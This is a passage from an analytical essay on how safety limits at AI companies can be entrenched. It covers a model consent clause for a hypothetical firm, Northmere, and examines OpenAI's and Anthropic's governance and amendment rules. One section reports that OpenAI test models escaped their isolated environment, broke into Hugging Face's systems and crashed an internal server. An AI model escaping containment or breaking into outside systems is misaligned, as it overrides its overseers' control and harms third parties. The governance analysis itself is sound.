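The third objection is that if nobody can dismiss the trustees for their decisions, they can veto changes out of vanity or political conviction. They can also withhold approval of a harmless correction until Northmere funds a cause they like. An arbitrator could remove a trustee for proven corruption, but it would be hard to prove that a trustee had vetoed a change in bad faith.

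### Fried and Reiter's argument for an investor override

Fried and Reiter develop that third objection in their study of "self-appointed mission guardians", who choose their own successors and can put a social mission ahead of investors' wishes. They call them "agents without principals" because nobody can replace them and no pay scheme can reward them for benefiting humanity. Guardians are fully insulated if investors cannot end the arrangement and partly insulated if investors can.

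Critics usually predict that guardians will do too little, because the company needs investors' money and employees own shares. Fried and Reiter accept that risk but argue that guardians may also do too much. Their worst case is "double trouble", in which the guardians hurt investors and also defeat their own mission. They find two examples:

- **Ben & Jerry's.** Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute over Israel, and the sales that the board had tried to end became permanent.
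- **OpenAI.** In November 2023 the directors of its controlling nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, apparently in part over safety. About 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, and several researchers known for their concern about safety later left the company.

The authors could find only these two companies with fully insulated guardians. They also considered the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, which self-appointed bodies control too. But those bodies need the companies' profits to pay for a school and for medical research, so their interests rarely conflict with the investors'.

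The authors therefore prefer an arrangement like Anthropic's, in which a large majority of stockholders can end the guardians' powers. They call this a kill switch and expect it to work mainly as a deterrent, because guardians who fear removal will avoid extreme steps and investors may never have to use it. Gioino quotes Fried as saying that, under this arrangement, guardians can push the company in a direction, "but they can't go too far".

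Fried and Reiter acknowledge that an override makes guardians less able to pursue their mission and more likely to do too little. But they argue that investors probably would not use the override if humanity were really in danger, and that public criticism or the government might stop them if they tried. They add that a cautious company may achieve little by itself, since competitors will take up the projects it abandons. In a footnote, they say they do not know whether fully insulated guardians at OpenAI would be good for society. They also disclose that Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

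The best reply is that both sets of guardians failed because they were too weak to carry out their decisions. Unilever controlled operations at Ben & Jerry's and overruled the board. *Social Mission Impossible*, a 2024 law review article, draws the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's and sees the danger in an unchecked parent company. At OpenAI, the staff and Microsoft defeated the directors without a formal override. Fried and Reiter can answer that guardians who feared dismissal would never have started these fights. That may be right, but avoiding the fights would have spared the investors without giving the guardians what they wanted.

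A veto over looser limits is also much narrower than the powers those guardians used. Northmere's trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive or start a boycott. They can only hold the company to limits its own board adopted. This can still be very expensive if a limit blocks the main product, but investors can read the limits before they buy shares.

The claim that investors would hold back in a real emergency is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose a release would earn Northmere's investors $10 billion but has a 1 per cent chance of doing $5 trillion of damage to the world. The expected damage is $50 billion. If the investors would bear a hundredth of that, their expected loss is $0.5 billion, so they gain by approving the release. Even well-informed investors who mean no harm could therefore use the override at the wrong time.

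Fried and Reiter make a good case against giving unaccountable people broad control over a company. Their case for letting investors cancel a veto over risk limits is weaker, because investors are among the people the veto is meant to restrain. Their warning about time still applies to Northmere, which cannot know who its trustees will be in twenty years. Fried told Gioino that designers should imagine successors "who are not as congenial" as today's guardians.

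### Testing the ways to allow change

The tests below start from the third version of the clause, which requires the votes of four directors, three trustees and two committee members to loosen a limit. The founder still owns 55 per cent of the voting shares. Three funds own 15, 10 and 5 per cent, and small investors own the rest.

The clause could end whenever holders of a specified large supermajority of the stock sign a document to end it. If the golden share's own terms include this power, the trust's class vote will not block it, for the same reason that the conversion at Mary's Gone Crackers succeeded.

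| Share of votes needed | Who can end the clause | People needed to loosen a limit, including four directors |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | The founder | 5 |
| Two-thirds | The founder and the largest fund | 6 |
| Three-quarters | The founder and two funds | 7 |
| 85 per cent | The founder and all three funds | 8 |

No trustee or committee member appears in any row. The founder can also replace the directors, so under a two-thirds threshold she and one fund manager could decide the matter on their own.

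The board can make a high threshold easier to reach by selling new shares to an ally, much as South Africa's government enlarged the Senate. If friendly holders have a fraction *f* of the votes and the threshold is *t*, the company must issue *x* new shares for each existing one, where

(*f* + *x*)/(1 + *x*) ≥ *t*, so *x* ≥ (*t* − *f*)/(1 − *t*)

With *f* = 0.55 and *t* = 0.85, *x* is 2. If the charter authorises enough stock, Northmere could sell a friendly buyer two new shares for every existing one. It would then take six people instead of eight: the founder, the buyer and four directors. Counting only shares that the same owner has held for two years would slow this down.

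A voting threshold can also be too high to reach. If small investors own a fifth of the shares after a listing and never vote, nobody can win the votes of 85 per cent of all shares.

Morley and colleagues explain that the majority needed to override Anthropic's trustees rises over time because the company gains experience and its technology becomes more powerful. They call the override a failsafe and the trust "a kind of modest experiment". If Northmere's threshold rose from two-thirds to three-quarters after two years and to 85 per cent after four, the number of people needed would rise from six to seven and then to eight.

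This schedule suits an untried arrangement because investors can end it easily if it goes wrong early. But it also gives an investor who is unsure about the trustees in month 23 a reason to act at once, before the next threshold applies. The schedule needs the clause's full protection, or the founder and the board could postpone the increases, as the Irish parliament postponed its referendum.

**Delay with a second vote.** Northmere could let the board loosen a limit alone if it votes for the change twice, a year apart, and publishes the proposal between the votes. The number of people who must agree would then fall from nine to four, all of them directors. The delay gives critics time to organise and may outlast a panic over a competitor's new model. It would do little to stop a majority that still wants the change a year later. Electing directors between the votes would not help, because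 the founder would elect both boards.

Letting bodies override a refusal by voting twice is safer if the second vote can replace only one missing consent. If the board and either outside body could override the other outside body this way, the easiest route would need four directors and two committee members, six people in all. The clause would also have to forbid using the procedure to shorten its own delay, because the House of Commons used a similar procedure to do that in 1949.

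**Expiry and renewal.** A clause that lapses after five years unless renewed forces people to reconsider it, but how well this works depends on who can renew it.

| Who can renew the clause | Who must withhold their votes for it to lapse | People needed to loosen a limit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The board | Four directors | 4 |
| The trust | Three trustees | 7 |
| Either the trust or the committee | Three trustees and two committee members | 9 |

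In the first row, four directors can block the clause's renewal and then loosen the limits themselves. The last row keeps the count at nine, but because renewal requires people to attend and vote, illness, vacancies or a missed meeting could end the clause without anyone deciding to end it. A duty to publish a review every three years would bring most of the benefit without this risk.

The board can already respond quickly to a new danger by adding a stricter limit in a new section of the framework, which takes four votes. But if the clause protects the new limit immediately, undoing a mistake made by four directors would take nine people, and sensible directors may hesitate to add any limit at all. A trial year solves this by letting the board withdraw its own addition with four votes during the first twelve months. After that, withdrawing it would take the usual nine people. A withdrawal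 must restore the earlier limits exactly, so that the directors cannot use it to weaken them.

### The model clause, fourth version

Northmere can combine an override with delay so that stockholders replace one refusing body instead of removing every veto. If three-quarters of the stock could stand in for the trust, the route would need four directors, two committee members and three stockholders, which is still nine people. Standing in for the committee would take ten. These four paragraphs follow the existing ones:

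> **11. Northmere must send the Trust and the Safety Committee the text of every proposed change to the framework at least 30 days before it takes effect, and must report any breach of this clause within two days of discovering it. Neither notice nor silence counts as approval.**
>
> **12. The Trust, and the company that holds the Safety Committee's share, may each enforce this clause in court at Northmere's expense. Northmere accepts that a breach would cause harm that money cannot repair. Only the body whose approval was missing may ratify a protected change afterwards.**
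>
> **13. If either the Trust or the Safety Committee refuses to loosen a risk limit, stockholders may approve the change in its place. They may do so only after twelve months, with the approval of the Board and the other body, and by three-quarters of the voting shares that the same owners have held for at least two years. Nobody may use this paragraph to change this clause.**
>
> **14. A stricter limit that the Board adds in a new section becomes a risk limit after twelve months unless the Board withdraws it first. A withdrawal may not weaken any other limit.**

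The last sentence of paragraph 12 matters because a voidable change can become valid through ratification. Without that sentence, the four directors who broke the rule might try to approve their own breach.

Paragraph 13 is the compromise that gives Northmere a way past trustees who have become unreasonable and lets the company tell investors that no single outside body can block it forever. But it is a weaker safeguard than the number of people involved suggests. The founder can choose the directors, and the two funds she needs may want the same profits she does, so the two committee members may be the only people on that route who do not answer to investors. A company that trusts its trustees more than its stockholders should leave the paragraph out and accept the risk of deadlock.

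## Testing OpenAI's arrangement

At OpenAI, the power to block a dangerous release comes from a class of shares, a board resolution, a contract and promises to two state attorneys general, rather than from a single consent rule like Northmere's. The company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has its own amendment procedure.

### What the restructuring changed

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 created a for-profit subsidiary that it controlled. In December 2024 it proposed to let the business run itself and leave the nonprofit to do charitable work. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, pressed it to change the plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control.

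The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation started with 26 per cent of the Group's equity, Microsoft with about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors with the rest. The Foundation also holds special Class N shares, which let it appoint every director of the Group.

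The nonprofit still lost a good deal. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the critics' group Not For Private Gain, describes how its role changed. The nonprofit used to have management-level control of the whole business, and OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would govern artificial general intelligence (broadly human-level AI). Now it chooses the Group's directors and has approval rights over safety decisions and some major corporate changes, but the Group's own board runs the business.

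The terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and in a statement of no objection from Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises her conditions, which largely match California's. Only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to the California memorandum, so California might have to enforce promises about the Group through the nonprofit.

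### The nonprofit's six approval rights

Paragraph 7 of the memorandum lists six things that the Group may do only with the nonprofit's prior written approval.

| What needs approval | Route this closes | What it may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the Group's corporate governance guidelines | Rewriting the board's internal rules | Rules in other documents, such as the Preparedness Framework |
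| Amending Article III of the charter, which states the mission | Replacing the mission | A merger that replaces the article |
| A "Deemed Liquidation Event" or a sale of material assets | Selling the business to a buyer with no such limits | Licences, and transfers to the Group's own subsidiary |
| Issuing more Class N shares | Giving an ally the same rights | Little |
| Creating shares that vote on the election of directors | Outvoting the nonprofit on board seats | Some issues of Class B stock |
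| Changing the charter or bylaws in a way that "disproportionately and adversely" affects the Class N holder's rights | Deleting those rights, including "by way of merger or otherwise" | Harm that is shared, disputed or unrelated to those rights |

The last item uses a variant of the Avatex wording, so the Group could not remove the Class N rights by merging into a shell company with a different charter. Delaware's statutory class vote also protects those rights from harmful charter amendments.

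But only that item mentions mergers. If a merger replaced the mission article, the Group could argue that it had not "amended" the article. The Juniper case shows that a Delaware court may agree, because the neighbouring clause mentions mergers and this one does not. The nonprofit would then need another of the six rights to block the merger. "Deemed Liquidation Event" usually means a sale or merger in which control changes hands, so a merger with the Group's own subsidiary might not count. The mission article is worth protecting explicitly from mergers because, according to Not For Private Gain, it also contains the rule that directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions.

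Because of the word "disproportionately", a change that hurts the nonprofit does not need its approval if it hurts others as much. For example, the Group's charter lets both the nonprofit and holders of two-thirds of the stock remove directors. A bylaw that made everyone wait 60 days before removing a director would slow the nonprofit down when it might need to act quickly, but the Group could say that the bylaw treated everyone alike. The word "adversely" could cause a similar dispute, and the memorandum does not let the nonprofit settle it. Northmere's clause, by contrast, counts any change to a risk limit as a loosening until all three bodies agree that it isn't.

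The approval right also covers only harm to the nonprofit "in its capacity as a holder" of Class N. The safety committee's approval right comes from a contract, so the Group could argue that weakening it takes nothing away from the shares. Delaware's courts read share rights narrowly in the Fox case, which would help the Group.

Conversions are another gap, because paragraph 7 does not name them. The Group is too new for the Delaware rule that extends merger restrictions to conversions, so the nonprofit would have to argue that "or otherwise" covers a move to Nevada. The memorandum leaves further detail to "definitive documents", which may close some of these gaps.

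The nonprofit's simpler defence against a hostile Group board is to replace it, which OpenAI says it can do at any time. Other stockholders can also remove directors, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the nonprofit picks the replacements. On the October 2025 figures, reaching the required two-thirds without the nonprofit would take Microsoft and most of the other holders.

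All of this depends on the Class N shares, which paragraph 2 lets the nonprofit's board give up without any other body's agreement. Giving them up would also end the six approval rights and the guaranteed control over board seats. The directors would still owe legal duties to the nonprofit's mission, and an attorney general could sue if they surrendered control for no good reason.

### Who can change the safety committee's powers

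None of the six approval rights covers the Preparedness Framework. The nonprofit influences safety policy mainly through its board's Safety and Security Committee. Under paragraph 11, the committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even where the company's risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee would keep this power if the framework were loosened, which is an advantage over a veto that covers only changes to the text.

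The committee got its powers from a written consent that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024. The consent was unanimous, as Delaware law requires when a board acts without a meeting. But a later board majority can normally replace it, so this part of the arrangement is as weakly protected as Northmere's original policy.

A resolution of the nonprofit's board does not by itself bind the Group, which is a separate company. Paragraph 9 therefore requires the two companies to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. The committee is not a party to this contract, so the nonprofit and the Group can amend it without the committee's consent unless the contract says otherwise. Under the memorandum, a different contract, through which the Group provides the nonprofit with staff and services, cannot end without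 the nonprofit's written consent, but the memorandum has no similar provision for the committee's contract.

The extent of the right is also uncertain. It has to be "consistent with current practice" as it stood before the restructuring, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), written six months earlier, gave the committee only "visibility" into processes and the ability to review decisions and demand information. It gave the full board the power to reverse decisions. A right to approve each release in advance would be much stronger than the committee's powers under that framework.

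There is some evidence that the committee can stop a release in practice. In May 2026, its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), the critics' follow-up report. This is encouraging, but because the company complied, these cases don't show whether the contract would have forced it to.

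The nonprofit's board could make the committee more compliant by changing its members, without changing the contract. The memorandum names Kolter as the first chair but does not protect him from replacement. It requires the chair to be a nonprofit director who is not on the Group's board, but sets no such condition for the other seats. The nonprofit's board could fill those seats with people who also run the Group, much as South Africa's government filled its Senate with supporters.

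### What the attorneys general can stop

The California Attorney General receives information about most of these changes but has no general right to refuse them.

| Change | What the memorandum requires |
|---|---|
| Material change to the committee's authority | Advance notice, with no minimum period |
| Material amendment of the committee's contract | A copy, "promptly" |
| New members of the committee | Nothing specific |
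| New version of the Preparedness Framework | Nothing specific |
| The nonprofit's consent to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside California | 21 days' written notice |
| Ending the memorandum | The attorney general's written consent |

Twenty-one days is enough time to prepare a lawsuit. Under paragraph 20, the attorney general can hire experts and charge the nonprofit for them. The paragraph also treats a notice that omits material facts as not filed, so OpenAI cannot start the 21-day period with a vague letter. Paragraph 11 has none of these provisions, so a notice sent the evening before the committee lost its power to halt releases would arguably satisfy it.

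Surrendering Class N is not on the 21-day list by name. It would probably count as a change of control, since it would end the nonprofit's guaranteed right to choose the whole board, but the drafters should have listed it explicitly.

The attorney general could argue that some changes are forbidden, even with notice. Paragraph 11 says that the committee "has and will continue to have" its authority to halt releases, and removing that authority would break the promise. The parties have agreed that a San Francisco court will decide their disputes. OpenAI could answer that the same paragraph requires notice of material changes to the committee's authority, which makes sense only if the nonprofit can make such changes. The two sentences are most consistent if the nonprofit may adjust the committee's role but not abolish its power to halt a release. The memorandum does not state this limit, which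 one more sentence could have made explicit.

The memorandum, in the final row of the table, is the strongest protection. OpenAI cannot end it alone, so a new board inherits every promise in it. This makes it harder to remove than the 2024 consent or the committee's contract. It still depends on an attorney general willing to hold OpenAI to it, and a future one could agree to end it.

Delaware's attorney general can act too. Her office represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice considers OpenAI's beneficiaries to be "all of humanity". Her conditions include advance notice of significant governance changes. A court might well block a change at her request, but she would have to persuade it.

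### Who can change the Preparedness Framework

Under the framework, one person decides whether to change it. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the company's standard process. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions in that process. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. The board may reverse a decision "where necessary", but a change can take effect without its approval.

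The committee's contract may add a consent requirement that the framework does not mention. The contract covers the Group's actions relating to "safety and security processes and practices", and rewriting the main safety document seems to be such an action. OpenAI could argue that the consent right covers only particular models and releases. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI has not published the contract, the 2024 consent or its reading of "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell which view the company takes.

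In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August it announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's "Critical" thresholds (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). OpenAI had not updated the framework by early September, according to Not For Private Gain.

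For such models, the April 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also states that OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches that level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising safeguards that the framework should already have contained, and that it had restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

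OpenAI had paused many of Astra's training and testing workloads until they met a higher security standard, and it publicly described the new safeguards. Whether that satisfied the rule depends on what counts as having "specified" the safeguards, and the framework gives the chief executive the final say. A company may not need to amend a limit if it has this much control over what the limit means.

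OpenAI published a second safety document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's AI rules. OpenAI says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework as well, including where its own practices go beyond the law. The critics consider the new document a weaker version. For instance, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level and covers models that only its staff use, while the new document lacks that halt and mostly covers models released to outsiders.

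SB 53 lets the state seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a developer breaks its own framework. If the newer document is the framework that SB 53 refers to, the stricter limits in the older one would have less legal protection, because OpenAI could loosen them without a statutory duty to publish and explain the change.

### Nine people on both boards

In early September 2026 the nonprofit had ten directors, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the Group's board. The memorandum required the nonprofit to have, by late October, a second director who served only the nonprofit. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to that seat. He is an AI safety researcher and government adviser who once led alignment research at OpenAI. He also joined the safety committee and attends the Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

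After his appointment, the nonprofit had eleven directors and the Group had nine, all of whom also sat on the nonprofit's board. Suppose, as at Northmere, that a decision takes a majority of all the directors on a board. The nonprofit then needs six votes and the Group five. If the boards had no members in common, a change that needed both boards' approval would take eleven people. Here it takes six, because five of the six who approve it for the nonprofit can also approve it for the Group. The change can pass even if Kolter and Christiano both vote against it.

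| Change | Who has to act | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loosen the framework, if the committee's right does not cover revisions | The chief executive | 1 |
| Loosen the framework, if it does | The chief executive, after the boards have ended that right or replaced the committee's members | At most 6 |
| Give up Class N | The nonprofit's board | 6 |
| Weaken Class N in the charter | Both boards and the stockholders | 6, plus enough stockholders |

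In the second row, the chief executive, Sam Altman, can be one of the six because he sits on both boards. The route has the same two steps as at Northmere. The directors first deal with the committee, and Altman then approves a looser framework. The count is "at most" six because fewer people might be needed if the committee agreed to the change.

The figures cover only voting power. Six directors who took this route to raise profits would breach their duties, and the attorneys general could sue them. Directors who sincerely believed the old limits were outdated would be much harder to challenge.

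OpenAI defends the shared membership as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to keep the mission and commercial success advancing together. This defense has some merit, because directors who sit on both boards know what the business is doing, and two boards with different members could block each other during an emergency. The charter also requires the Group's directors to ignore profit when they decide safety questions, and the memorandum requires annual training for anyone who serves on both boards.

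Not For Private Gain doubts that even conscientious people can keep the two roles apart. It argues that if the shared directors end up loyal mainly to the business, the nonprofit's power to hire and fire the Group's directors becomes "effectively meaningless". Its later report found that six of the ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Three of them run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

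The critics are right about the structure, whatever one thinks of the directors. A second approval protects against the first body's mistakes only if different people give it. Two of the nonprofit's eleven directors serve only the nonprofit, but six would have to do so to ensure that it could never approve anything without at least one vote from outside the Group's board.

### The evidence so far, and a stock market listing

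The Hugging Face incident tested whether the committee knows enough to use its powers. According to Not For Private Gain, agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. Resuming the tests was the kind of safety decision the committee oversees, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee beforehand. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation. Not For Private Gain adds that the committee's members are part-time directors, and reports finding no sign that the committee has dedicated staff.

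The critics' point-by-point review nevertheless rated OpenAI compliant or presumably compliant on most of the terms that matter here, including the Class N rights and the committee's power to halt releases. For several of these terms, "presumably" means only that nobody outside OpenAI has seen evidence of a breach. Christiano (2026), the committee's newest member, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI could make its arrangement easier to judge by publishing the 2024 consent and the committee's contract.

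The next test may be a stock market listing. Not For Private Gain reported no known amendment to the Group's charter as of early September 2026, but it cites a CNBC report that OpenAI's finance chief had told employees to expect a public company in 2027 or sooner. Companies often rewrite their charters before they list. Any rewrite that singled out Class N for worse treatment would need the nonprofit's approval, and California would get 21 days' notice before the nonprofit approved it.

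The committee's contract is less protected because paragraph 7 doesn't cover it. If new investors wanted to narrow the approval right, the six directors who can act for both companies could agree to it. California would have to be told in advance of any material change, but to stop it, the state would have to convince a court that the memorandum forbids it.

OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty before it goes public. The nonprofit must already approve any change to the corporate governance guidelines, whether or not the change is harmful. A rule in those guidelines against loosening the Preparedness Framework without the committee's consent would at least take the decision away from the chief executive. However, only six people would be needed to repeal the rule, unless the nonprofit also had more directors of its own.

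## Testing Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic's board can change the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has no vote on the policy, but it elects most of the directors who do. How well this protects the policy depends on how much control the trustees have over the directors they choose and on who can take away the trust's powers. Anthropic changed some of the rules on both when it adopted a new charter for its stock market listing in November 2026.

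### The 2023 design

Directors normally answer to the stockholders who elect them, as Anthropic notes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its own account of the design. Anthropic wanted some directors to be chosen by people with no money at stake, so it created a class of stock, Class T, which has no claim on profits, and gave it to a trust with five financially disinterested trustees.

The trustees use their Class T stock to elect and remove directors. The share of the board they could elect grew in steps, reaching three of five seats by November 2024. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so the board cannot fill the trust with allies as Northmere's board could fill its safety committee.

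The design allowed three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees could agree on a change with the board, or with the other stockholders. Under the failsafe that Morley and colleagues describe, a large supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent.

At first the public did not know how large that supermajority had to be. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or even abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

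### What the 75 and 85 per cent thresholds meant

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, later quoted the thresholds from a copy of the charter that the blogger had obtained from the state of Delaware. Stockholders could change the Class T provisions in either of two ways.

| Path | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One vote of all the voting stock except Class T | At least 75% | At least 85% |
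| Three separate votes, all of which had to pass: | | |
| – the founders' voting common stock | More than half | At least 75% |
| – the Series A preferred stock, from an early funding round | More than half | At least 50% |
| – all other voting preferred stock | More than half | At least 75% |

Changing the article that contained the amendment procedure took the same votes, so the procedure had double entrenchment.

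Until November 2025, holders of more than 25 per cent of the votes could block a change on the first path. After that, a little over 15 per cent was enough. Opponents also had to block the second path by controlling enough of one of the three groups, such as more than a quarter of the founders' shares.

The second path could take far fewer votes than the figure of 85 per cent suggests. Let *F*, *A* and *P* be the percentages of all votes held by the founders, the Series A investors and the other preferred investors. From November 2025, the smallest total that could carry the second path was

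0.75*F* + 0.5*A* + 0.75*P*

Suppose, using invented figures, that the founders had 20 per cent of the votes, the Series A investors 10, the other preferred investors 40 and the employees 30. The second path would take 50 per cent of all votes: 15 from the founders, 5 from the Series A investors and 30 from the other preferred investors. Before November 2025, when a bare majority of each group was enough, it would have taken just over 35 per cent. The employees could have blocked the first path by themselves but would have had no say on the second.

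Stockholders could not amend the charter alone, however. At least 75 per cent of the board, or four of the five directors, also had to approve. Once the trust had filled its three seats, any two of its directors could block the amendment.

### Where the stockholders' override was

The board's role is hard to reconcile with a failsafe meant to work against the trustees' wishes. So is the class vote that Delaware law gives the trust as the only holder of Class T. The AI Lab Watch post also cites a clause that seemed to forbid the company to disempower the trust while Class T existed, but says this reading is probably mistaken.

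Anthropic amended the charter again in September 2026. A close reading of that version in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no provision that let other stockholders override the trust. They could convert Class T into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. The author concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which governs the trustees.

An override in the trust agreement could get past every protection in the charter. Suppose the agreement lets a supermajority of stockholders replace the trustees or tell them how to vote. They could take this first step without amending the charter. The new or obedient trustees could then give every consent the charter requires from the trust, and surrender its Class T stock.

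Outsiders could not check for such a route when loops published the analysis on 7 October 2026, because neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement mentioned in the charter was public. The voting agreement might restrict whom the trust can appoint. loops thought Anthropic might publish both agreements as part of the listing.

### Five classes of stock after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to offer them, describes five classes of common stock.

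| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T (one share) | The trust | Electing and removing the trust's directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" |
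| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

(Anthropic's Class N has nothing to do with OpenAI's Class N, which carries the power to appoint directors.)

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the final prospectus, reports that the trust elects four of the board's seven directors and the general vote elects three. Because Class F has a majority of the general vote, the founders can fill those three seats without support from the public.

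Class F does not depend on how much stock the founders own, and selling more shares to the public does not dilute it. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the share, it votes in the same proportions as Class A. The share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the founders' company. The founders may also give it up ten years after the listing, while Class T has no expiry date.

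The listing made part of the charter easier to change. An amendment ordinarily needs approval from the board and a stockholder majority, and four founders acting together now control that majority. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, are both founders and directors, so the four directors and four founders needed could be as few as six people. Unless the new charter requires a larger vote, those six could make any amendment that does not harm another class's rights. They could change a promise about safety elsewhere in the charter, but not the trust's right to elect directors, which belongs to Class T.

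### What the employees vote on

The registration statement's cover page describes Class E only as voting on limited matters. The most specific public account of those matters is in 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a TechCrunch report. In that account, one of the trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. When the trust chooses someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve, which sends the decision to a vote of the employees. Zinner also found an additional approval requirement for one of the trust's four seats.

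This mechanism probably explains why the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. If he means the designated seat, the founders and employees can only stop the trust from filling or emptying that seat as it likes. They cannot put their own candidate in the seat or abolish the trust in this way, and they have no say over the trust's other three directors.

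But one seat can decide a close vote. The founders' company elects three of the seven directors, who need one more vote for a majority. The designated director could supply that vote, and the trust might be unable to dismiss them for it.

The founders are also represented on the committee that can start this process and challenge the trust's choices. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have independent directors choose board candidates, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on its nominating and governance committee.

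The employee vote formalizes a power that OpenAI's staff used to bring Altman back in 2023. A vote over one seat is a milder way to resolve such a conflict than a threatened walkout. It also lets employees support the trust, which they might do if they thought the founders were taking too much risk. But employees who own shares may gain from the release that the trustees want to stop.

### Who can end the trust now

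According to 凤凰网, the trust continues until holders of 85 per cent of the common stock vote to end it, or until it decides to end itself with the board's approval. The stockholder vote is an override. For the trust to end itself, three of the five trustees and four of the seven directors must agree, seven people in total.

The strength of the 85 per cent threshold depends on which shares count towards it.

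| Who counts | Votes needed to end the trust | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Class A and Class F | The founders' 50.1%, plus about 70% of Class A | The founders alone, or about 30% of Class A |
| Class A only | 85% of Class A | Just over 15% of Class A |

In the first row, the founders need another 34.9 percentage points from Class A's 49.9 to reach 85 per cent, which is about 70 per cent of the Class A votes (34.9 ÷ 49.9 ≈ 0.70). Nobody could end the trust without the founders, but the founders would need much less than 85 per cent support from the public.

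Under the second reading, the founders could still come close to blocking a vote by themselves. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. About a third of the company's stock is Class N, which cannot vote, so the founders together hold very roughly 15 per cent of Class A. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake, and as they do so they will lose most of this blocking power unless the new owners vote with them.

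Amazon and Google, with 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company after the offering, have no ordinary votes under either reading, so these two large commercial partners are not among those who could end the trust. But their Class N shares generally convert to Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so later buyers could gain votes that Amazon and Google lack.

The company's nominating and governance committee is notified before the trustees fill a vacancy, but according to Zinner, the existing trustees make the appointment by majority vote. Trustees still serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. A majority of trustees could therefore drop a colleague within a year, which makes the trust easier to take over from inside than from outside.

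### Seats on the board and a veto over the policy

All these protections concern the trust's power to choose directors. The July 2026 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy still only requires the board to act "in consultation with" the trust, so the board can change the policy even if all five trustees object.

A full board that decides by majority could therefore loosen the policy with four directors' votes, without changing the trust's share. In this respect the trust is weaker than Northmere's, which cannot choose any directors but can block a looser limit with three votes.

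| What someone wants to change | Who has to act | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| The safety policy | The board, after consulting the trust | 4 |
| The trust's existence, with its agreement | The trustees and the board | 7 |
| The trust's existence, without its agreement | Holders of 85% of the common stock | Thousands, unless a few large holders have enough votes |

Raising the 85 per cent threshold to 95 would do nothing for the first row, because that route does not involve the stockholders.

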